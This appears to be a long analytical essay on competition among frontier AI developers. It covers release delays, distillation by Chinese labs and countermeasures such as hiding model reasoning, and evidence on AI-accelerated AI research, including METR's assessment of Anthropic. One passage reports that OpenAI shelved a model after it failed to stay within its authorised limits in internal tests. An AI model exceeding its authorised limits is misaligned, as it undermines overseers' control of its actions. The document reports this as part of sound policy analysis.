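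Anthropic offers a version with fewer safeguards, called Mythos, to approved organisations. Mythos 5 was never publicly released, so independent testers could not evaluate it. They also could not evaluate its successors' restricted abilities in biology and cybersecurity, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model with different safeguards. Public rankings could therefore miss an unusually large lead in one of these areas, such as the one Claude Mythos Preview may have had in hacking.

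### Models that nobody outside can test

The most serious problem is that all these dates are release dates. Developers have a model before they release it, so the dates don't show when a developer first had a capability.

Dating models by announcement instead of release can greatly change the length of a lead, as o3 shows. Epoch's table lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Google DeepMind held first place with Gemini 2.5 Pro for the three weeks before that release. If first place went to whoever had announced the best model, Google's lead would disappear, and OpenAI would have led without a break from September 2024 to November 2025. That lead of over 14 months would be longer than GPT-4's.

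This alternative count is unfair to Google, which must also have had Gemini 2.5 Pro for some time before releasing it. In addition, OpenAI changed o3 before releasing it. A fair count would require knowing what each company had in-house on each date.

Outsiders sometimes get to examine unreleased models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz describes a METR report on Model 4, an internal Anthropic system. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, so Anthropic already had a newer model at about the time it released Mythos 5.2. METR had also tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

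Mowshowitz considers Model 3 and Model 4 reasonably close in capability, so the public record was probably only slightly out of date in this case. Every developer also delays its releases to some degree. If all of them held their models back for three months, the gaps between developers would match the gaps between their released models. The public record is badly wrong about leads only if some developers hold models back much longer than others.

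### Whether leads have grown or shrunk

The gap between the top two companies has widened and narrowed without a clear trend. When o1 came out in December 2024, it was about eight points ahead of any other company's model. GPT-5 was three points ahead in August 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro was just over one point ahead that December. In February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 were a third of a point apart. The gap grew to five points when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April, and it had almost vanished again by June.

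One large release is weak evidence that a lead has started to grow. Data from December 2024 to February 2026 showed the lead shrinking steadily, while data from February to April showed it growing. A forecast that extended either trend would have been wrong two months later.

The contest was also close in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index with 53 points each. But Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63, so the same budget would cover more than twice as many tasks on Astra. A developer can have a large lead in cost even when its model is only tied in capability, and that lead matters a great deal if it wants to run thousands of copies of the model.

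After the November releases of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable first at its most expensive setting, but one setting lower, the top models tied at 62, according to Mowshowitz. The companies' ranking therefore depended on how much a tester was willing to spend.

High scores do not guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index. The first developer whose model meets that standard could gain a large commercial advantage from a small lead on the index.

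Chinese developers' lag behind US developers fell by almost half after GPT-4 and has stayed at seven to nine months since. Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4. By the scores in Epoch's 2026 tables, they took about seven months to pass o1, nine to pass o3 and eight to pass GPT-5. In mid-June 2026, seven months after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's best model still scored a quarter of a point below it.

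Moonshot's Kimi K3 may have reduced the lead further in July. Besides winning in front-end coding, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 less than two months after Opus came out, Axios reported, in a broader comparison of text answers by the testing site Arena. But Arena measures which answers people prefer, and a model can write more appealing answers without being better at difficult work.

The lag for open-weight models has risen from three months to four, which is too small a change to show that the leaders are pulling away. The three-month figure is an average over almost three years, but the four-month figure covers only five months, so one or two late releases in that period could account for the difference. The best score Epoch reports has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, so a stable lag in months has meant a roughly stable lag in points.

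Leads among released models shrank after GPT-4's first year and have mostly stayed about the same size since. There is no public evidence that any company's lead has begun to grow from year to year. But one company has been in first place for most of the period, which suggests a small recurring advantage in research or money more than a lead that any company could take.

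## How rivals catch up and whether secrecy can stop them

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first major reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept the method secret and showed customers only summaries of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, just over four months later. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, about three points below the full o1. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

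If DeepSeek caught up by training R1 largely on o1's answers, OpenAI could have slowed it down by restricting access to o1. But if DeepSeek only needed to know that o1's approach worked, OpenAI would have had to keep o1's existence secret, which would have meant not selling it.

### What followers can learn

Sometimes a rival can catch up knowing little more than that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after the first had done it. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, far outperformed its competitors. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of DeepMind's design had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

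Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method behind o1 within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the rumour is true, keeping the method unpublished gave OpenAI almost no protection from a rival with similar staff and compute.

Published papers reveal much more, but they help leaders as well as followers. DeepSeek has published methods that reduce the memory a model needs and the computing power reinforcement learning takes, and any American developer can use both.

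Staff who change employers also carry knowledge to rivals. Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, both returned to China from the United States. But most researchers in their position stay. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian also reports that leading Chinese developers pay only about an eighth as much as American ones. Moves between employers therefore probably do more to keep American developers close to one another in capability than to help Chinese developers catch up.

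Developers also buy training material from specialist suppliers, including expert answers to hard questions and reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that a computer can mark. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, frontier developers pay a premium for the newest material, and suppliers often sell it to others far more cheaply months later. A follower that waits can therefore get the same training for less money. Qian says Chinese developers still buy this kind of material because China's own industry for it is at a very early stage.

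A follower can also catch up by stealing. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage as one of three ways China could close the gap, along with getting more compute and distilling American models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a Chinese company stealing the weights of a leading American model. Weights would be much more valuable than design files, because a thief with enough chips could run the model at once.

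All of these channels except stolen weights leave the follower with a lot to do. Even a company that understood a new method the day it was released would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers with relatively little compute, spend much more of it on experiments than on final training runs. If they could simply copy the leaders' methods, they would not need so many experiments.

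### What distillation transfers

DeepSeek's experiments with its own R1 model provide some of the best public measurements of distillation. The company trained smaller open-weight models from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples generated by R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against R1's 97%, and 62% on a set of difficult science questions, against R1's 72%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science, where guessing would score 25%.

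The savings in compute vary just as widely. On the mathematics problems, distillation matched ordinary training that used at least a hundred times as much compute, but on the science questions it matched only several times as much. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation makes a follower's compute as useful as several times as much, but doubts that this is enough to make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

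One reason is that distillation covers only part of the training. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) draws on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models. Beren says that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a good start, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards, which the follower has to do itself. Developers could instead pay human experts to write the starting data, but that is slower and much more expensive.

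Distillation is also a poor way to overtake a rival. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reasoned that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly ever let ByteDance surpass it. The Information reported another motive, that ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

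### Converting compute into months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that distillation has shortened Chinese developers' lag behind American ones by about 6.5 months, according to ChinaTalk. IFP calculates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. Subtracting the effect of distillation leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measured.

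A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so by this estimate each doubling corresponds to about 3.25 months. Distillation recovers 6.5 months, or two doublings. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that covers AI risk, therefore compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

At one doubling every 3.25 months, a year of progress is equivalent to a roughly 13-fold increase in compute. That rate seems reasonable. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that better methods halve the compute a model needs every eight months. If so, the compute used in frontier training runs must grow about 4.6-fold a year to account for the rest, and it has grown at roughly that rate.

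However, other reasonable inputs give very different answers. Epoch AI uses a tenfold gap in compute. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a fivefold gap, but between the two countries rather than their leading companies.

The value of a doubling of compute is also uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Its median estimate is that the requirement halves every 2.9 months, and its weighted average is a halving every two months. At those rates, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in 8 to 12 months, even if its own compute did not grow.

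The table shows the lead that each set of inputs implies. The last column shows that lead minus the measured lag of seven months. Copying, or something else, has to account for the difference.

| Compute advantage | Months per doubling | Lead from compute alone | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 3.25 | 13 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 3.25 | 10.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 5-fold | 3.25 | 7.5 months | 0.5 months |
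| 16-fold | 2.9 | 11.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 16-fold | 2 | 8 months | 1 month |

Copying could still be important even though the numbers in the last column are small. MIRI's estimate covers followers' models as well as leaders', and some followers probably learned from stronger models, so its fast rates may already include some of the benefit of distillation.

The evidence behind IFP's 6.5 months is also thin. ChinaTalk calls it useful but scarce, and cites DeepSeek's R1 experiments as an example. Those experiments used small student models, and DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could read all of its reasoning. A company that distils Claude wants to train a much larger model and can see much less of Claude's reasoning, so the saving could be larger or smaller than in DeepSeek's experiments.

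Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the Chinese lag could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. That article puts the present lag at three to six months, so his estimate implies a lag of somewhat less than 6 to 12 months.

In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, instead of the present six or seven, if they could not follow them in any way. This estimate covers cheaper data, borrowed ideas and theft as well as distillation, so ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is probably a little more than IFP's 6.5 months.

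ChinaTalk's figure seems to rely on release dates. The newsletter says the true American lead is about two months longer, because American developers hold back their best models. With those two months added, rivals that did not follow American developers would lag by more than 15 months, longer than the 13 months IFP expects from the difference in compute. The two estimates agree only if both ignore unreleased models.

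### How much Chinese efficiency explains

Chinese developers may be close behind because they are good at research. Kyle Chan told a US House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent. He pointed to innovations that Chinese developers have published and American researchers recognise. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* adds that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain. However, Kimi K3's most striking result was in coding, where ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have copied the most.

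A follower needs less compute than the leader did simply because it trains its model later, even if its methods are no better than anyone else's. The low compute needs of Chinese models, which many people also point out, therefore don't by themselves show better methods. At MIRI's two rates, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 11 in seven months, so a Chinese model that matches a seven-month-old American one with a fifth of the compute has done no better than the general trend.

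Scarce compute pushes developers to economise, and DeepSeek has done this very well. However, Epoch AI sees no reason to expect that companies with little compute will find new methods much faster than companies with a lot. Testing an idea at scale takes compute, and the richest companies can also pay researchers the most. DeepSeek's published methods also help its American rivals, so publishing them narrows the gap only to the extent that DeepSeek benefits more than those rivals do.

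Chinese companies probably could not have stayed this close without skilled researchers, since turning copied answers into a strong model takes skill. But skill alone is a less convincing explanation of how companies with a sixteenth of the compute stay only seven months behind. Nobody has separated the effect of skill from that of distillation, and IFP's estimate that distillation makes up half the difference could easily be off by several months in either direction.

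### Attempts to stop distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate's judiciary committee that Anthropic had counted over 16 million interactions from more than 24,000 accounts. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and concentrated on multi-step coding tasks.

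Anthropic's September report described a much larger effort, in which five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million collected by Alibaba in three months. Earlier, Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that independent developers rely on distillation because they lack data, and that large technology companies need it much less. If the September figures are right, they count against this argument, because Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies.

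The figures are Anthropic's own count of the customer messages it judged to be distillation. The rise from 16 million to 180 million may partly reflect better detection. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. In a paper about the state of AI in 2028, it urges policymakers to tighten controls on chips and disrupt Chinese distillation.

The US government has made similar accusations. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers and called distillation "the core" of their strategy. Several leading Chinese developers deny this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique.

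Outside evidence shows that distillation is common in China, but not how much it helps the best Chinese models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. As The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports, they show companies and universities using American models to train smaller Chinese ones, often for use in industry. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, considered the effect of the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February mixed and hard to know, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

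In response, the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to press reports that Fudan University cites. Anthropic and OpenAI also now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic has also begun charging for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation.

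Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its hired testers now succeed in recovering hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Both figures are self-reported. Anthropic can count only the harvesting it recognises, and OpenAI's testers may be more or less skilled than a determined rival.

Even a cut of this size could leave distillers with a lot of data. A 90% cut would reduce 180 million messages to 18 million, more than Anthropic reported in February, and a 99% cut would reduce them to 1.8 million. If an exchange contains around 10,000 tokens, as Lambert has suggested, 1.8 million exchanges contain 18 billion, over four times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. But followers learn less from each token when the reasoning behind it is missing.

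Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills better than others. In mathematics the answer may be a single number, so the reasoning contains nearly everything worth learning. Coding is harder to protect because, as ChinaTalk points out, customers have to see the code the model writes for them. Coding is also the skill most useful for AI research.

Chinese developers may be falling further behind. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that their lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. Reportedly, DeepSeek was struggling with the loss of visible reasoning, while Zhipu had delayed new models because of new American limits on renting chips abroad. Since the limits on chips and on distillation tightened at about the same time, we could not tell from a wider gap alone which of them had caused it.

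The usual way of measuring a lag would also be slow to show the effect. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, distinguishes two measures. The usual one is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, and the other is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Suppose a follower is seven months behind by the usual measure, and losing access to American models halves its speed. It will now need 14 months to reach the leader's present level, but the usual measure will still put it seven months behind today.

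Limits on distillation can also hurt small American developers, many of which train their models on stronger models' answers. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that broad rules against the practice would probably harm American AI more than Chinese AI. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they set new restrictions. If the rules stopped small companies from distilling, the largest developers would have fewer challengers at home as well as abroad.

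### Models that developers keep to themselves

Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot use. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while there is evidence that Chinese developers rush to release theirs. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead. This adjustment is a personal estimate, but it fits the examples of o3, which OpenAI announced almost four months before release, and Anthropic's internal Model 4.

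In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with proofs that a computer can check, so outsiders could verify some of the results without using the model. But they could not find out how OpenAI had trained it or what else it could do. Rivals still learned that such a model was possible. Similarly, the most useful thing DeepSeek learned from o1 may have been that a model like it could be built.

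Developers sometimes hold a model back because they think it is unsafe. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Holding a model back adds to the developer's real lead only if the developer keeps using the model internally. The developer gains much less from a model that is too unreliable to trust on the company's own computers.

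Secrecy is expensive for companies that depend on sales. Anthropic's measures against distillation might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. At the reported revenue rate of $65 billion a year, that is roughly $3 billion to $5 billion. Withdrawing its models from sale would cost it the full $65 billion. Kokotajlo's scenario of a company that goes quiet for five years therefore looks harder for a commercial developer now than it did in 2019, unless a government or a very rich owner funds it.

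But a developer can sell its second-best model and keep the best one for its own research, or offer the best one only to approved customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Commercial pressure limits this kind of secrecy most when the developer's lead is small. A developer two months ahead that holds its best model back for three months will lose customers to a better product, while a developer a year ahead could hold back for six months and still sell the best model on the market.

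### What delayed release does to a lead

Suppose an American developer releases a model two months after finishing it, and a Chinese developer matches it seven months after the release. The public sees a seven-month lead, but the real lead is nine months. If the American developer instead waits another six months to release the model, for a total of eight, how far the Chinese developer falls back depends on how much it relies on released models. The table assumes that a follower that relies on them entirely falls back six months, and one that relies on them for half of its progress falls back three.

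| Follower's reliance on released models | Real lead | Lead the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Entire | 15 months | 7 months |
| Half | 12 months | 4 months |
| None | 9 months | 1 month |

In this example, delay never shortens the real lead, but it can make the public lead look much smaller. In the second case, someone who followed only released models might conclude that China was catching up when it had fallen three months further behind.

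ChinaTalk also concludes that longer delays would probably preserve the true American lead and might widen it. If its estimate that following accounts for about half of the Chinese position is right, the second row is the closest. But the example assumes that the American developer keeps improving at the same speed with less revenue, and that its methods do not leak while it waits.

It also assumes that only the Chinese developer is following. If one American company delayed its releases and its American rivals did not, they could take its customers and use the money to catch up. These rivals have far more compute than the Chinese developers and can hire the leader's engineers, so they depend less on copying its released models. Secrecy and limits on distillation are therefore likely to lengthen the American lead over China more than any one company's lead over its American rivals.

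## Whether AI that improves AI widens the leader's margin

A follower that always stays three months behind the leader can still fall further behind in capability. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.19 times as capable as the follower. That ratio grows only if progress speeds up.

Suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Capability then rises as 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the date and *T* is the date at which the formula gives infinite capability. If the follower repeats the leader's path after a delay *d*, the leader is more capable by a factor of

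(*T* − *t* + *d*) / (*T* − *t*)

If the follower is three months behind, the leader is 1.25 times as capable as the follower a year before *T*, twice as capable three months before, and seven times as capable half a month before.

Real growth would hit some limit before *T*, such as a shortage of chips. If the leader stopped improving half a month before *T*, the follower would reach the same level three months later, and the sevenfold advantage would be gone.

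The delay can also change. If spillovers had cut it to one month by the time *T* was three months away, the leader would be only 1.33 times as capable as the follower. The formula assumes that the follower automates its research three months after the leader and just as fully. A follower that could rent equally good AI at once would lose less ground, while one without enough chips to run thousands of AI researchers would fall further behind in time as well as in capability.

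Yudkowsky's fast takeoff requires growth to accelerate like this. Sytsma's RAND model took the strength of the feedback as an input, while other researchers have tried to estimate it.

### Returns to software research

Better software lets a developer run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same chips. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last.

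Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its efficiency doubles the research it can do in a month. The first doubling takes 12 months. If each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next three take about 9, 7 and 5 months. If each needs three times as much as the one before, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, studied how quickly past research effort had improved AI algorithms and concluded that the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, and that ideas in AI are probably getting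 harder to find. In the same post, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is reported as replying that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went very quickly from failing at sums to solving famous problems.

The most detailed attempt to measure the feedback comes from nine economists, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if a developer's staff and compute stayed the same. In their model this happens if the product of three numbers is above 1:

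- how fast algorithms improve, relative to the growth of research effort;
- how much research effort rises when the AI model gets better;
- how much the model gets better when algorithms improve.

They set the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The feedback then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%, since 4.5 such increases roughly double it.

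The estimate of the actual figure starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also applies only to people's work, and they cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. Under a standard formula for combining inputs, quadrupling the productivity of that third raises total research effort about 1.6-fold, or 3% a point. The feedback would then have a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*,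 which says the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The economists list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with research effort still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so a figure of 9% would exceed it. They also believe the effect of each point is growing. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

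### Whether experiments hold research back

A developer with a million automated researchers would still have to test their ideas on real chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

If a developer has enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month and every advance takes a fixed number of experiments, ten times as many researchers would not speed up its progress. But if the researchers could spot bad ideas by thinking harder, each advance would take fewer experiments.

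Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is near zero when neither input can replace the other and above one when they replace each other easily. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for compute and research labour. In their main model the two were strong substitutes, so limited compute would not necessarily stop an acceleration. In a second model, which accounted for experiments growing along with frontier AI models, the elasticity was about zero. In a later paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

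Eth and Davidson had already considered this bottleneck, and also the months it takes to train a new model from scratch. They replied that with better algorithms, experiments and training runs need less compute, so both could get faster. This answer works well if small experiments are informative, but less well if researchers must test each idea at the scale of the newest model, because that scale keeps growing and offsets the reduction in compute.

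Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers randomly vary how much labour and compute they give research teams, then compare the teams' progress. As a cheaper alternative, developers could ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Human work can be a bottleneck too. Claude now writes so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If coding takes up half of a ten-week project and AI does it ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half weeks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this kind of limit by letting better AI shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. It also assumes that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, but it leaves out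 limits on experimental compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration.

An acceleration might also fade once AI has made the easy improvements. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, research can at most double that use. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help pick the low-hanging fruit.

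METR tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made 82 improvements that together cut the training time 33-fold, and each further 1% reduction took a person about 16 hours of work. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each trying to speed up an already highly optimised version. The Decoder reported that they made only small contributions. METR published this test in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, so newer models may do better.

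If experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, the developer with the most chips gains the most from automating that research, but a rival with enough money can buy chips too. If experiments are not the bottleneck, a developer whose AI is slightly better at research could gain a growing advantage that rivals could not match with money alone.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI research. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the developers.

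In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps people with much of the rest, so the true speed-up could be larger.

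The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed still needed human help. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing no growth in the length of real research tasks its AI can handle.

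OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use agents much more than before. In an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At the August rate, that would be roughly $150,000 over a working year. Researchers may be giving agents many more short tasks, which would fit both the higher spending and Naam's reading.

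Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability progress. In September, the company reported no sustained doubling due to AI in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5.5. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both November statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

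### An outside look at Anthropic

METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR had examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the pace rose 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

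METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the increase. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean AI alone had raised the pace about 1.8-fold. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

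Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index also covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next year but said it had little confidence in this finding.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that, in informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort really doubled and the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5, the gain per point would exceed the 15% threshold. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and one person's productivity can rise far more than a company's.

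METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic may have been partly catching up, since OpenAI had the best model for most of the time before October 2025. A company that draws level with the leader improves faster than the frontier does.

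Epoch AI's public index fits the lower figure better. Its best score rose 17 points, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024. If the pace of 14 had doubled in October 2025, the best score would have risen by about 28 points between those two models. If the pace had instead increased to 1.4 times its old level, the score would have risen by about 20.

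Unreleased models might explain the difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after it, but argues that the internal models rule this out. METR's data included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, which Epoch's September score could not reflect.

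METR's report changed some people's forecasts. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who had earlier argued for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon. But forecasts revised because of the report are not independent evidence that it is right.

### Whether the most automated developers have pulled away

Among released models, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has left the other behind. Their best models tied on the Artificial Analysis index in September, and Anthropic's narrow first place in November depended on running its model at the most expensive setting. If automation already gave its heaviest users a growing advantage, one of the two companies should be leaving the others behind.

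Anthropic seemed to have a commanding lead in the spring, when it announced Claude Mythos. Within months the race looked more even, and many people considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as good as Claude Opus 4.7, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. However, Anthropic also had Mythos, which was stronger than Opus 4.7 but not sold to everyone.

Stanford HAI (2026) reported that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on the Arena ranking. Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points, which means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. But this was before most of the reported automation.

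The similar scores are weak evidence against a growing advantage, because all the big American developers are automating their research at the same time, as Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes. If three companies speed up equally, none pulls ahead of the other two. *2027*, a post by therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill."

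No one can rank the companies by how much they automate, because they disclose different information. Anthropic publishes the share of its work that is automated, OpenAI publishes spending and task lengths, and Google's leaders have made only general remarks. Even a good ranking wouldn't show whether automation had put a company ahead, since a company that was already ahead could use its better model to automate more.

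Chinese developers have fewer chips on which to run automated AI researchers, so they might offer a better comparison. They have stayed seven to nine months behind American developers since GPT-4's lead ended. If the gap grows now, automation could be a cause, but so could the tighter limits on chips and distillation.

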